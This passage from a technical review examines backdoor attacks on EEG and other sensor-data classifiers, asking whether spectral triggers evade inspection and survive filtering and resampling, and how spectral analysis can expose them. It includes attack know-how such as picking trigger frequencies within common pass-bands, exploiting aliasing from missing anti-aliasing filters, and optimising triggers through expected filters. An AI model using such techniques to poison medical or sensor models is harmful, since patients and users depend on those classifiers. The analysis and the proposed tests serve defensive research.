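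Preparing a backdoor for JPEG compression and autoencoders makes it less effective when the attacker can poison only a little data. On CIFAR-10 with 0.2% poisoned, Hammoud and Ghanem's attack had an ASR of 72.3% without preparation, 18.0% with preparation for JPEG and 3.1% with preparation for both defences. These figures are for images that had not gone through either defence. With 3% poisoned, all three versions exceeded 98%. But on GTSRB with 3% poisoned, preparation for JPEG lowered clean accuracy from 97.5% to 93.7%, a drop that a careful customer might notice.

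Retraining the detector on the smooth trigger reduced the attack success rate (ASR) the most, by about 80 points. Zeng and colleagues did not then optimise a new trigger against the retrained detector, so the result assumes that the attacker does not adapt after the defender retrains.

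## Do spectral triggers escape inspection of the waveform?

A defender can also look for triggers by examining a recording's readings in time order, without computing a spectrum. The main ways of doing this differ in what the defender needs.

| Check | What the inspector needs | Needs the clean original? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at a plot | Experience with similar recordings | No |
| Limits on readings or jumps | The sensor's normal range | No |
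| Anomaly detector | Clean recordings of the same kind | No |
| Distance from the original | Both versions of the recording | Yes |

Attackers can measure the distance between the clean and triggered recordings because they have both. An inspector usually has only the recording that arrived, unless the sensor keeps its own log or a second sensor measured the same thing. Without the original, an inspector also cannot check whether a change stays within the amplitude caps used in attack papers, such as Jiang and colleagues' limit of 10% of the signal's range.

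The attacker's role determines which recordings an inspector can see. FreqBack's attacker trains the model and can keep the poisoned data private, so only triggered inputs reach the victim. Professor X's attacker supplies poisoned training data, which the victim has time to examine but can rarely examine in full. In Liu and colleagues' emotion dataset, each person contributed 3,394 one-second windows per session over three sessions. If about 3% of the training windows carry a trigger, a reviewer who looks at 200 random windows will see about six triggered windows, and the attack stays hidden only if all of them look ordinary.

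### Equal energy, different visibility

Consider a window of 200 samples and a pulse that raises five neighbouring readings by 0.5. Its energy is $5\times0.5^2=1.25$. A sinusoid of amplitude $a$ that completes a whole number of cycles in the window has energy $200a^2/2=100a^2$, so the two are equal when

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{1.25}{100}}\approx0.11.$$

The pulse is about 4.5 times as high as the sinusoid, yet both are the same distance from the original. FreqBack's penalty on trigger size is the same for both because it depends only on energy. An amplitude cap of 0.3 would rule out the pulse but allow an attacker to move all 200 readings by 0.3, a change with more than 14 times the pulse's energy.

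Spreading a trigger over time helps hide it when the signal is noisy. Suppose the clean readings vary randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pulse raises five consecutive readings by 2.5 standard deviations, which a reviewer will probably notice. The sinusoid never moves a reading by more than about half a standard deviation, so it is easy to miss on a plot.

Spreading a trigger out protects it less against a computed detector. A detector built for the trigger's exact shape multiplies the recording by that shape and adds up the products. In this noise, the result shifts by $\sqrt{1.25}/0.2\approx5.6$ standard deviations when either trigger is present. A detector that measures only the window's total energy would see a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations, again for either trigger. Knowing the shape therefore helps a lot, and anyone who finds one example of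 a fixed trigger can learn its shape. Jiang and colleagues argue similarly for triggers that differ from sample to sample, because a victim who discovers a few of them still can't remove the rest.

On a flat or smooth signal, spreading the trigger out can make it easier to notice. If the standard deviation is 0.01, as it might be for a slowly changing temperature, the sinusoid's peaks are 11 standard deviations high, and a plot would show a regular ripple across the whole window. The pulse would also be visible, but a reviewer might mistake a single bump for a real event, such as someone opening a door.

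The ripple's frequency also affects how easily it is detected. A simple anomaly detector might predict that each reading will equal the previous one and flag large errors. The pulse causes an error of 0.5 where it starts and another where it ends. A sinusoidal ripple causes errors of at most 0.035 if its period is 20 samples, and up to 0.16 if its period is four. On a smooth signal, slow ripples are harder for this detector to find, and a very slow one may look like ordinary drift. High-frequency ripples escape it only if the signal is already rough.

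### Do fewer dimensions make hiding harder?

Jiang and colleagues argue that a trigger is harder to hide in a time series than in an image, because a time series usually contains fewer numbers and has less freedom to vary. They expect fixed patterns in particular to be more noticeable. Huang and colleagues use an extreme case, the RacketSports data, which has only 30 time steps per recording. Their Static trigger overwrites 15 of them.

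A simple model explains why size matters. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of $N$ readings, with weights of similar size. If an attacker moves every reading by $\varepsilon$ in the most useful direction, the sum changes in proportion to $\varepsilon N$. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each reading changes the sum only in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt N$. The trigger's strength relative to the noise is therefore proportional to

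$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{\sigma\sqrt N}=\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt N}{\sigma}.$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, while one of the single-channel series that Huang and colleagues used has 200 readings. By this formula, the changes to the photograph could be about four times smaller for the same effect. This factor is only a rough guide because real pixels and readings are not independent and real networks are not linear.

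By the same reasoning, the argument applies only to small recordings. One second of EEG in the emotion dataset has 62 channels of 200 readings, or 12,400 values, four times as many as the photograph. Meng and colleagues' EEG attack worked with pulses of 0.5% of the channels' average standard deviation, so time-series triggers need not be large. How people view the data may also matter, because a line plot shows each reading as a height, which makes small irregularities easier to see than a slight change in a pixel's colour.

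Jiang and colleagues propose a generator network and describe its poisoned samples as realistic and undetectable by human inspectors. They present the method as an application of generative adversarial networks, in which the generator normally learns to fool a second network that is learning to tell generated samples from real ones. The published training algorithm has no second network and trains the generator only to make the classifier choose the target label, so the 10% cap is the only part of the algorithm that limits visibility.

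How well that cap hides a trigger depends on the signal. In a heart trace whose main spike rises 1 millivolt above the baseline, the cap allows changes of about 0.1 millivolts. The small wave before the spike in a normal heartbeat is similar in size, so a trigger within the cap could hide or imitate that wave.

### FreqBack's plots

FreqBack and Professor X both offer example plots as evidence that their triggers are invisible in the time domain, but no results from human reviewers or anomaly detectors.

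Huang and colleagues plot poisoned samples from the Eye dataset, which contains EEG recordings of people with their eyes open or closed. They conclude that FreqBack is stealthy because it alters fewer positions than the other attacks and makes smaller changes. Eye is a favourable choice, because even PGD and Static triggers did well on it, so a faint trigger can probably succeed. FreqBack may need larger changes on UWave, where those two attacks did much worse.

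The claim about size also fits poorly with the paper's spectral plots, in which FreqBack's largest changes for the LSTM on Eye are several times PGD's. The plots do not strictly contradict the claim, because a few tall peaks can contain less energy than many low ones. The total energy and largest change for each attack would show whether the claim is correct.

Altering few positions is also hard to combine with altering few frequencies. If a change to a series of $N$ readings is nonzero at $N_t$ positions and has $N_f$ nonzero DFT coefficients, then

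$$N_t\,N_f\ge N.$$

An Eye recording has 200 readings per channel, so a trigger that alters only 20 of them must have at least ten nonzero DFT coefficients. FreqBack could still produce a trigger that is short in time, but only by spreading it over more of the spectrum.

The same set of plots includes saliency maps, which mark the parts of a recording that most affect the model's output. They suggest that the model responds strongly to FreqBack's trigger, which helps explain why the attack succeeds but is little evidence of whether a person would notice the trigger. The paper's numerical measure of stealth is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on untouched recordings. This is a reasonable way to judge whether customers will notice a faulty model, but it would be the same however conspicuous the triggers were.

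### Professor X and expert-visible shapes

Liu and colleagues pay more attention to what a specialist would see. They use same-class triggers to preserve a seizure's spikes and a reward for high frequencies to make the changes look like noise.

Liu and colleagues plot epilepsy recordings before and after the attack, along with the difference between them. With the high-frequency reward, the clean and altered recordings are almost identical. They describe the recordings altered without the reward as conspicuous next to the clean ones. The attack borrows amplitudes from real EEG in both cases, so the improvement comes from the choice of frequencies. This weakens the view that triggers hide best when attackers take them from real signals.

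However, comparing a triggered recording with its original doesn't show whether it would look suspicious on its own. It might differ clearly from the original and still look like ordinary EEG, or stay close to the original but contain a small feature that a specialist would question. The plots also show only one example per class, while an attacker can pair each of the four true classes with three wrong targets. A seizure's spikes are most at risk in these mismatched pairs.

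A specialist might see more than noise in high frequencies. Arroyo and Uematsu (1992), whom Liu and colleagues cite, studied high-frequency EEG activity at the start of seizures. Unusual activity of this kind could therefore attract attention in an epilepsy clinic.

Borrowing amplitudes from another recording has one advantage over adding a sinusoid of fixed amplitude, which is that the blend automatically adjusts to how much activity is normal at each frequency. For example, Liu and colleagues filtered the emotion recordings to keep 0.3 to 50 hertz. A strong component at 80 hertz would look out of place after that filter, but a trigger taken from another filtered recording is also weak at 80 hertz.

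The attacker can also alter the signals from fewer electrodes, which leaves more of the recording untouched. The table gives ASR in per cent when a tenth of the frequencies are altered.

| Share of electrodes altered | ASR, emotion | ASR, epilepsy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.5 | 81.4 |
| 20% | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| 50% | 81.3 | 94.4 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 97.8 |

On the epilepsy data, altering about two of the 23 channels gave an ASR of 81.4%, so a reviewer who looked at only a few channels might miss the trigger. On the emotion data, altering about six of the 62 electrodes gave an ASR of only 48.5%, compared with a chance level of 33.3%.

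Liu and colleagues also label their comparison attacks "stealthy" or "non-stealthy" without testing the attacks on reviewers. CompMT, which they call stealthy, shrinks some epilepsy recordings to a fifth of their normal height. A reviewer would notice the difference on a plot with a fixed scale. The change has 64% of the original signal's energy, so it would also be very large on a distance measure.

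PulseMT, which they call non-stealthy, uses pulses 0.3 and 0.8 standard deviations high. These are 60 and 160 times the relative height of the smallest pulse that worked well for Meng and colleagues. The two teams processed their recordings differently, and a clean-label attack probably needs a stronger trigger, but "non-stealthy" clearly does not describe every pulse.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing individual samples with two general backdoor defences. STRIP mixes an input with clean samples and checks whether the model's predictions stay unusually certain. Spectral Signatures was tested on 500 triggered samples mixed with 5,000 clean ones. Neither defence separated triggered recordings from clean ones. These experiments test whether the attack evades detection, but both defences examine the model's response, so the claim that people would not notice the altered waveform remains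 untested.

A small test with human reviewers could have an EEG specialist judge 100 recordings, half of them triggered, without seeing the originals. Someone who guessed would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. An equivalent test for an anomaly detector would be to train it on clean recordings, set its threshold to flag, say, 1% of them, and count the triggered ones it catches. The triggered recordings should include the harder cases, such as UWave gestures for FreqBack and seizure recordings with a non-seizure target for Professor X.

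## Do spectral triggers survive filtering and resampling?

A trigger that goes unnoticed on a plot must still work after any processing between the point where the attacker adds it and the model. A trigger added at the sensor passes through the whole chain, from the amplifier to the final scaling of the data, while one added to the finished arrays just before the model avoids all of it. Success with the finished arrays is therefore not evidence that the same trigger would work from the sensor.

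Some early attacks on brain-computer interfaces needed an extra module between the preprocessing and the classifier. Meng and colleagues consider this hard to install because a real system may combine the two in one unit. They designed their pulse to enter while the EEG is being recorded. They tested it only on existing recordings and left a hardware version to later work, so the effect of real electrodes and amplifiers on the pulse is unknown.

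The two main spectral attacks add their triggers later in the pipeline. In the FreqBack experiments, Huang and colleagues added triggers to samples that were ready for the classifier. In the Professor X experiments, Liu and colleagues blended amplitudes into one-second segments, and they had already down-sampled and filtered the emotion recordings.

### Filters in training and filters added later

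The effect of a filter also depends on whether the model was trained with it in place. If the victim applies a filter with frequency response $H[k]$ to every recording, in training and in use, a trigger with spectrum $P[k]$ becomes $H[k]P[k]$ in the poisoned training samples, and the model learns this weakened version. During the attack, the same filter changes the trigger in the same way, so it still matches the version the model learned.

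A filter weakens the trigger and the clean signal at the same frequency by the same factor. If the trigger has an amplitude of 2 and the clean signal has an amplitude of 1, a gain of 0.2 reduces them to 0.4 and 0.2, so the trigger is still twice as strong. A network trained on filtered data can learn to amplify that frequency again. Training may be harder because other frequencies now dominate the recording, but the trigger is certain to be lost only if the gain is zero or so low that rounding errors and later noise mask what remains.

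If a defender adds the filter after training, the model has learned the trigger $P[k]$ but receives $H[k]P[k]$, which may be too weak to activate the backdoor. The filter also makes clean signals differ from the training data, so the model's clean accuracy may fall.

An attacker who only supplies data must cope with the victim's usual processing, but training then fits the model to whatever remains of the trigger. An attacker who delivers a finished model can also tell the customer how to prepare the data, choosing steps that suit the trigger. A cautious customer could still add a filter, at the risk of lower accuracy.

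### A worked EEG chain

The experiments in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* include a typical chain. The motor-imagery recordings, originally sampled at 250 hertz, were reduced to 128 hertz and then filtered to keep 4 to 40 hertz. Suppose an attacker adds a sinusoid at the sensor, and the filter's upper edge is a fourth-order Butterworth filter, a common design whose gain falls smoothly:

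$$|H(f)|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/40)^{8}}}.$$

A 10-hertz trigger passes almost unchanged. At 60 hertz, $(60/40)^8\approx25.6$, so the gain is $1/\sqrt{26.6}\approx0.19$, and about 19% of the trigger's amplitude remains.

A 90-hertz trigger is above the new Nyquist frequency of 64 hertz, so a proper anti-aliasing filter removes it before the sampling rate changes. Without that filter, the trigger reappears at $|90-128|=38$ hertz, inside the pass-band, and the Butterworth filter then leaves about 78% of it. The table assumes a matching fourth-order filter at the lower edge of 4 hertz.

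| Trigger at the sensor | Frequency after resampling | Amplitude left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 2 Hz | 6% |
| 10 Hz | 10 Hz | 100% |
| 60 Hz | 60 Hz | 19% |
| 90 Hz, with anti-aliasing | – | almost none |
| 90 Hz, without anti-aliasing | 38 Hz | 78% |

Small changes to the chain alter these figures considerably. Engineers often run a filter forwards and then backwards over a recording to cancel the filter's phase shifts. This squares the gain, so less than 4% of the 60-hertz trigger would remain. If the band-pass filter comes before the resampling, it weakens the 90-hertz trigger to about 4%. Resampling still moves the trigger to 38 hertz, but with a twentieth of the strength it would have if the filter came last.

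Because 250 is not a multiple of 128, the software must estimate values between samples instead of just discarding some. Linear interpolation without an anti-aliasing filter would shift about 64% of the 90-hertz trigger to 38 hertz and add a weaker copy of about 20% at 32 hertz. The band-pass filter would then let most of both through.

An attacker who knows the chain can compensate for it. If the chain has a gain of 0.19 at 60 hertz, the attacker must make a 60-hertz trigger about five times as strong at the sensor for it to reach the model at full strength, which makes it easier to notice in the raw recording. Aliasing is an easier method if the victim has left out the anti-aliasing filter. The attacker adds a 90-hertz trigger, and resampling moves it into the band that the model uses. Someone who checks only the 4–40 hertz band of the original recording will miss it.

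The same arithmetic applies to inaudible triggers for speech models. A 21-kilohertz tone can be recorded in audio sampled at 44.1 kilohertz. If the victim resamples the audio to 16 kilohertz, a proper anti-aliasing filter removes the tone. Without a filter, the tone shifts to 5 kilohertz, where it is audible.

### Cycles per second and cycles per sample

Resampling leaves a 10-hertz trigger at 10 hertz but changes the number of samples in each cycle. This changes the input to a convolutional network, whose short filters, called kernels, respond to patterns measured in samples. At 250 samples per second, each cycle of the trigger spans 25 samples, but at 128 samples per second it spans 12.8.

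Two of the networks that Liu and colleagues attacked have kernels 32 samples long. A kernel of that length covers about 1.3 cycles of a 10-hertz wave sampled at 250 hertz, and 2.5 cycles at 128 hertz. If a network trained at 250 hertz received data sampled at 128 hertz, it would process the 10-hertz trigger as if it were a 19.5-hertz wave. A backdoor that depended on a narrow range of frequencies would probably fail.

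However, the brain's own rhythms would shift by the same factor, so clean accuracy would probably suffer too. For this reason, a victim who changes the sampling rate normally retrains the model. The new kernels then fit both the rhythms and the trigger at the new rate, and the backdoor survives as long as the trigger's frequency is below the new Nyquist frequency.

Resampling causes less trouble for a trigger that the attacker specifies by DFT index, as long as the window's duration stays the same. In one-second windows, index 10 corresponds to 10 hertz at any sampling rate. However, the DFT amplitude of a given wave grows with the number of samples, so an attacker who stored a trigger spectrum at one rate must rescale it for another.

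A defender could also stretch or compress each recording in time by a small random factor. Stretching a recording by 10% without changing the sampling rate lowers a 10-hertz wave to 9.1 hertz and a 40-hertz wave to 36.4 hertz. In a one-second window, the 10-hertz wave moves by about one DFT index and the 40-hertz wave by almost four. The defence should therefore disturb precise high-frequency triggers more than low-frequency ones, but it is usable only if the classifier tolerates the same stretching of clean recordings.

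### Professor X after preprocessing

Liu and colleagues tested Professor X by training EEGNet on poisoned recordings that had been processed further. They used two filters and one down-sampling method. The table gives percentages for the standard attack and the attack success rate (ASR) of a variant without the reward for spreading the trigger over the spectrum.

| Task and processing | Clean accuracy, standard attack | ASR, standard attack | ASR, no spreading |
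|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, no further processing | 53.5 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| Emotion, below 20 Hz removed | 51.2 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Emotion, above 30 Hz removed | 46.3 | 89.2 | 33.3 |
| Emotion, down-sampled | 51.8 | 90.8 | 80.7 |
| Motor imagery, no further processing | 32.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Motor imagery, below 20 Hz removed | 28.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Motor imagery, above 30 Hz removed | 32.9 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
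| Motor imagery, down-sampled | 32.1 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Epilepsy, no further processing | 49.7 | 94.4 | 25.0 |
| Epilepsy, below 20 Hz removed | 49.2 | 91.4 | 86.4 |
| Epilepsy, above 30 Hz removed | 49.4 | 85.6 | 25.0 |
| Epilepsy, down-sampled | 51.6 | 81.8 | 24.9 |

The paper labels the first filter only "20 Hz low". It must remove low frequencies, because the variant's high-frequency triggers survived it on the emotion and motor imagery tasks but disappeared under the other filter, which removed everything above 30 Hz.

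The standard attack survived every test. Its attack success rate fell by at most three percentage points on emotions and stayed at 100% on motor imagery. The largest drop was on epilepsy, from 94.4% to 81.8% after down-sampling. The paper gives an average of 92.0% for the three processed versions of the epilepsy data, but the three individual results average 86.3%, so the reported average understates how much processing weakened the attack.

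Spreading the trigger probably explains most of this robustness. For example, a one-second window at 200 samples per second has frequencies up to 100 hertz, and the attacker alters a tenth of them. Ten frequencies spaced 11 hertz apart, starting at 1 hertz, would include three below 30 hertz. If the attacker chose similar frequencies, EEGNet learned the backdoor from a few altered frequencies at half of the electrodes after the filter had removed the rest.

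Without spreading, removing all frequencies above 30 hertz reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to exactly chance on the emotion and motor imagery tasks, which suggests that the trigger no longer affected any prediction.

The epilepsy results for the variant are harder to interpret. Its ASR was already at chance before any further processing, so the filter cannot have caused the failure. Removing the frequencies below 20 hertz then raised ASR to 86.4%. The filter may have removed strong slow activity that had kept the network from learning the trigger, or the table may contain an error. In either case, the other two tasks provide the clearest evidence that spreading helps.

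Down-sampling was probably an easy test. The label "25% down" could mean a reduction by a quarter or to a quarter of the original rate. For the emotion recordings, that would be 150 or 50 samples per second, with Nyquist frequencies of 75 or 25 hertz. The variant's triggers disappeared when the filter removed everything above 30 hertz, yet they kept an ASR of 80.7% after down-sampling. Down-sampling to 50 samples per second with an anti-aliasing filter would also have removed them, so a reduction by a quarter is more likely. That reduction would have removed almost nothing, because the recordings contained little above 50 hertz after their original filtering. Alternatively, the down-sampling may have had no anti-aliasing filter and folded the triggers to lower frequencies.

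In all these tests, the network trained on data that had passed through the same processing. The tests show that a data provider's backdoor can survive a victim's routine pipeline, but they do not cover a filter that a defender adds after training. The table also compares Professor X only with its own variant, so it is unclear whether borrowed spectra withstand these filters better than pulses or other triggers do.

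### Narrow pulses after preprocessing

The pulse used by Meng and colleagues is not a spectral trigger, because they define it in time, but it is a useful comparison. It starts before down-sampling and filtering, and its spectrum is easy to calculate. If a pulse of height $a$ lasts a fraction $d$ of each period, the sinusoid at $m$ times the repetition rate has an amplitude of

$$A_m=\frac{2a}{\pi m}\,\big|\sin(\pi m d)\big|.$$

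For the pulses in the main experiments, $d=0.1$ and the repetition rate is 5 hertz. The amplitudes fall from $0.20a$ at 5 hertz to $0.13a$ at 25 and $0.05a$ at 40, and reach zero at 50. Any high-pass filter removes the pulse train's constant average. Nearly 90% of the remaining energy is between 1 and 40 hertz. An ideal filter that keeps only that band would round the pulses but hardly lower their peaks.

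Meng and colleagues filtered two of their datasets to 1–40 hertz and the third to 8–30 hertz. The narrower band removes the strongest component, at 5 hertz, and everything above 30 hertz, but keeps about 60% of the energy. The table gives results in per cent for the largest pulses. The feedback task is to detect a person's brain response to a spelling system's mistake, and the image task is the target-detection experiment described at the beginning. The traditional classifiers combine a learned mixture of the channels with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

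| Task | Pass-band | Pulse height (share of standard deviation) | ASR, unpoisoned EEGNet | ASR, poisoned EEGNet | ASR, poisoned traditional classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback errors | 1–40 Hz | 30 | 8.9 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| Motor imagery | 8–30 Hz | 150 | 5.0 | 86.6 | 37.5 |
| Target images | 1–40 Hz | 1 | 0.7 | 98.4 | 99.5 |

The pulses survived ordinary preprocessing in all three tasks. The traditional classifier for motor imagery resisted the backdoor best, but the filter does not fully explain this, because EEGNet learned the backdoor from data filtered to the same pass-band.

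The necessary pulse height varied greatly between the datasets, which Meng and colleagues attribute to differences in raw signal size. Raw EEG can contain slow drifts much larger than the brain activity being studied. If a raw channel has a standard deviation of 1,000 microvolts, mostly from drift, a 1% pulse is 10 microvolts high. A 1-hertz high-pass filter removes most of the drift but leaves the pulse, which may then be as large as the remaining activity. The percentages in the target-image experiment may therefore greatly understate how large the pulses were relative to the data the network received.

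Two further experiments are relevant to filters added after training, although neither used one. In the first, the attacker used pulses of different heights in training and testing. On target images, success rates were similar for test pulses with heights between 0.4% and 1.0% of the standard deviation. A filter that only reduced the pulses to 40% of their height might therefore leave this backdoor working.

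In the second, Meng and colleagues changed the period and width of the pulses between training and testing. ASR was high for all combinations of periods of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds with widths of 5, 10 and 15% of the period. Changing the period from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds at a fixed 10% width halves the number of samples each pulse and each period spans, as halving the sampling rate would. The backdoor still worked, so it did not depend on an exact set of frequencies. However, the EEG itself was not compressed, so the experiment is only a partial substitute for a resampling test. Pulses with a period of one second worked less well on some datasets, perhaps because each trial contained only one or two of them.

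### Processing across channels

Some preprocessing combines channels instead of frequencies. EEG voltages are measured relative to a reference, often the average over all electrodes. Meng and colleagues point out that if an attacker adds the same pulse to every channel, subtracting this average removes it completely.

The attacker can avoid this by using fewer channels. A pulse of height $a$ on a tenth of the channels raises the average by $0.1a$, so re-referencing leaves $0.9a$ on those channels and adds $-0.1a$ to the others. When Meng and colleagues added pulses to randomly chosen subsets of 10 to 30% of the channels, success rates were mostly similar to those with all channels, and sometimes higher. This supports the idea, but the experiment did not directly test the attack after re-referencing.

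Professor X should be less affected by this step. The attack alters half of the electrodes, and the change at each one depends on that electrode's own amplitude and phase, so the changes are unlikely to be identical across the scalp. Subtracting the average would still remove any part they share.

The spatial filter in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* is at the opposite extreme. It multiplies the channels by a matrix $W$, and an ordinary frequency filter $h$ treats every channel alike. The order of the two steps therefore makes no difference:

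$$h*(Wx)=W(h*x),$$

where $*$ stands for filtering in time. The same is true of linear resampling. A frequency filter still reduces the information in the recording, but it cannot undo the mixing of channels on which the backdoor depends. Filtering and resampling are thus poor defences against this attack, while re-referencing, which also mixes channels, could change its trigger.

### Which frequencies should an attacker choose?

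A trigger is safest from filtering at frequencies that the victim's task needs, because the victim cannot remove them without losing accuracy. But the trigger also competes there with the features that the model should learn. For example, a 10 hertz trigger in motor-imagery data would pass through Meng and colleagues' 8–30 hertz filter, but it would have to stand out from brain rhythms at the same frequency. The attacker may need a stronger trigger or more poisoned samples, and either makes discovery more likely.

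A trigger at an unused frequency has less competition, so a network may learn it from a weaker signal. But a defender can remove that frequency with little loss of accuracy. For example, on motor imagery, removing everything above 30 hertz reduced the ASR of Professor X without spreading from 100% to 25%, while clean accuracy rose from 29.8% to 32.2%. On emotions, the same filter also stopped the attack but lowered clean accuracy by four points.

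Spreading the trigger avoids a choice between the two, and it barely lowered ASR on either of these tasks. A spread trigger is probably easier to see, though, because its lower-frequency parts, which survive a low-pass filter, are more likely to change recognisable shapes in the recording.

An attacker can choose trigger frequencies within the usual pass-bands. EEG pipelines often keep roughly 1–40 hertz, so a trigger between 10 and 30 hertz will get through most of them. An attacker who is unsure which filter will be used could train or test against several likely ones. FreqBack would need only a small change to do this, because a linear filter is easy to differentiate through. The optimiser would calculate the loss after the filter and adjust the trigger's coefficients accordingly.

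### Filtering as a defence

The defence experiments in the main part of the FreqBack paper include no filtering or resampling. Huang and colleagues tested pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean data hardly activate; trigger inversion, which searches for a small change that sends all inputs to one label; and a form of fine-tuning that resets the final layer and retrains the classifier. All three examine or alter the model without changing the input's spectrum, so FreqBack's resistance to them does not show whether its triggers would survive filtering.

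In FreqBack's ablation, triggers restricted to low frequencies worked about as well as unrestricted ones. This suggests that a low-pass filter alone would be a weak defense, because an attacker who expected it could use only the frequencies it keeps. However, the low-frequency triggers were never passed through a filter, and they may have been larger than the others. A filter might still remove an important part of the trigger if the attacker did not expect it.

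The Professor X tests give a rough idea of how much clean accuracy a defender would lose by filtering. Removing everything above 30 hertz lowered clean accuracy on emotions by 7.2 points, and ASR rose by 3.5. Removing everything below 20 hertz from the motor-imagery data lowered clean accuracy from 32.3% to 28.5%, which is about half of the classifier's margin over guessing (25%), and ASR stayed at 100%. ASR fell more than clean accuracy only on epilepsy, where removing the high frequencies lowered ASR by 8.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.3, but 85.6% of the attacks still succeeded. Small differences mean little, because the same unfiltered classifier has a clean accuracy of 47.7% in the main results and 49.7% in these tests.

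These accuracy losses apply to a classifier retrained on filtered data. They would probably be larger if the filter were added to a finished model that had not been trained on filtered data, though the filter might also weaken the backdoor more. On images, smoothing removed some faint triggers but often lowered clean accuracy, and attackers who knew in advance about a defence such as JPEG compression could train the backdoor to survive it. A malicious EEG provider could similarly run triggered recordings through common filters before adding them to the training data.

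Simple smoothing is a low-pass filter with a less even response. Averaging five neighbouring samples at 128 samples per second leaves about 78% of a 10-hertz trigger and 25% of one at 38 hertz, and it removes 25.6 hertz completely. Smoothing weakens any useful activity at those frequencies by the same proportion. Resampling to a lower rate and back has a similar effect, because only frequencies below the lower rate's Nyquist frequency survive. Choosing that rate at random makes the cutoff harder to predict, but a trigger below the lowest possible cutoff always survives.

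Quantisation, which rounds each reading to a fixed step, can fail to remove a trigger smaller than half a step. Suppose an EEG has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts and a trigger has an amplitude of 0.2 microvolts. Rounding to whole microvolts does not erase the trigger, because the EEG's own fluctuations move readings across the rounding boundaries and the trigger makes some of these crossings more likely. The rounding error has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 microvolts, far less than the variation already in the network's input. On a nearly constant signal, such as a slowly changing temperature, the same rounding could remove the trigger altogether.

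Lossy compression that discards weak frequency components could remove faint triggers from sensor data, as JPEG does from images. It would work best at frequencies where the clean signal is also weak, so triggers could survive at the strong frequencies that the compression must preserve.

A defender who knows which frequencies the task needs can remove the others with a simple filter, and the attacker then has to use frequencies where the trigger overlaps with the signal. To test whether filtering stops the attack, one could train a backdoored model without the filter, then add the filter and measure attack success rate and clean accuracy before and after retraining on clean filtered data. The attacker should know the pass-band in some trials, since a published preprocessing routine is easy to look up.

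## Can spectral analysis expose triggers in sensor data?

To avoid filtering out useful frequencies, a defender can leave the data unchanged and look for the trigger in the spectrum. They can examine the spectrum of a single recording, the average spectrum of many recordings, or the frequencies the trained model responds to. A developer who trains on recordings from a malicious provider can do all three, but a customer who buys a finished model has no poisoned training data to average.

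### A weak sinusoid in one recording

Suppose clean recordings are white noise with a variance of 1 and 200 samples each. The expected power at every frequency is then $N\sigma^2=200$. A trigger sinusoid of amplitude $a=0.05$ that completes a whole number of cycles has a DFT amplitude of $Na/2=5$ and a power of 25, so it raises the expected power at its frequency from 200 to 225.

In the periodogram of a single recording, the power of white noise at each frequency follows an exponential distribution, so its standard deviation is as large as its mean. With a mean of 200, the defender must set the threshold at $200\ln100\approx921$ to flag only 1% of clean recordings at the trigger's frequency. That threshold flags only about 1.6% of triggered recordings, even if the defender knows the trigger's frequency.

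The same trigger is easy to detect at a quiet frequency, such as one outside the pass-band of an earlier filter. If the clean power there is only 2, the trigger raises it 13.5-fold, to 27. A threshold of 9.2 flags 1% of clean recordings and about 98% of triggered ones. A defender who searches all 99 frequencies between zero and the Nyquist frequency needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms at 1% overall, but would still flag about 80% of triggered recordings. Attackers also have reason to avoid quiet frequencies because a filter can remove them with little loss of clean signal.

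### Averaging over many recordings

Averaging periodograms reduces the random fluctuations. Let $P$ be the clean power at a frequency, $T$ the trigger's power and $p$ the share of windows that carry the trigger. Over $M$ independent windows, the trigger raises the average by $pT$, and the standard error of the average is $P/\sqrt M$. The expected rise equals three standard errors when

$$M=\left(\frac{3P}{pT}\right)^2.$$

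For the sinusoid in white noise, this gives 576 windows if all of them carry the trigger and about 230,000 if 5% do. Halving the sinusoid's amplitude cuts its power to a quarter, so the defender needs 16 times as many windows.

These figures are optimistic. With exactly 576 windows, the test detects the trigger only about half the time, because random variation is as likely to lower the average as to raise it. Searching 99 frequencies with a limit of three standard errors also gives a false alarm in about 13% of clean datasets. If the sinusoid completes 10.5 cycles in the defender's window instead of 10, its energy spreads over several DFT indices, and the strongest has a power of only about 10. The defender would need about 3,500 windows instead of 576.

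At a quiet frequency where the clean power is 2, the formula gives 23 windows for a poisoning rate of 5%. On average, only one of those windows carries the trigger, so checking recordings one by one makes more sense than averaging them.

The calculation also assumes that the defender knows the clean power exactly. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the trigger raises the average power from 200 to 201.25, about 0.6%. If the reference recordings come from other people or another machine and their power at that frequency differs by 2%, the test will detect that difference whether or not there is a trigger, and more data will not help.

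### Phase, varying triggers and class labels

A periodogram discards phase information that can help the defender. If the trigger has the same phase in every window, the defender can average the complex DFT coefficients before squaring them, which is equivalent to averaging the waveforms. The noise tends to cancel because its phase differs between windows, while the trigger remains. For the same false-alarm rate at one frequency, the number of windows needed falls from 576 to about 53 if all carry the trigger, and from about 230,000 to 21,000 if 5% do.

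Averaging windows exposes the trigger only if the windows stay aligned with it. If a defender cuts a continuous recording at arbitrary points, the trigger has a different phase in each window, and averaging no longer makes it stand out. In some experiments, such as those that record the brain's response to a flashing image, the clean signal is also aligned with the window. Averaging then preserves both signals, and the defender needs clean trials of the same kind for comparison.

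Triggers that vary from sample to sample are harder to find. Suppose each triggered window contains the same sinusoid, but at one of ten frequencies chosen at random. The average rise in power at each frequency is a tenth as large as with a fixed frequency, so a test of one frequency needs 57,600 windows even if all carry a trigger. A defender who knows the ten frequencies can add up their power and needs only 5,760 windows, still ten times as many as for a fixed frequency.

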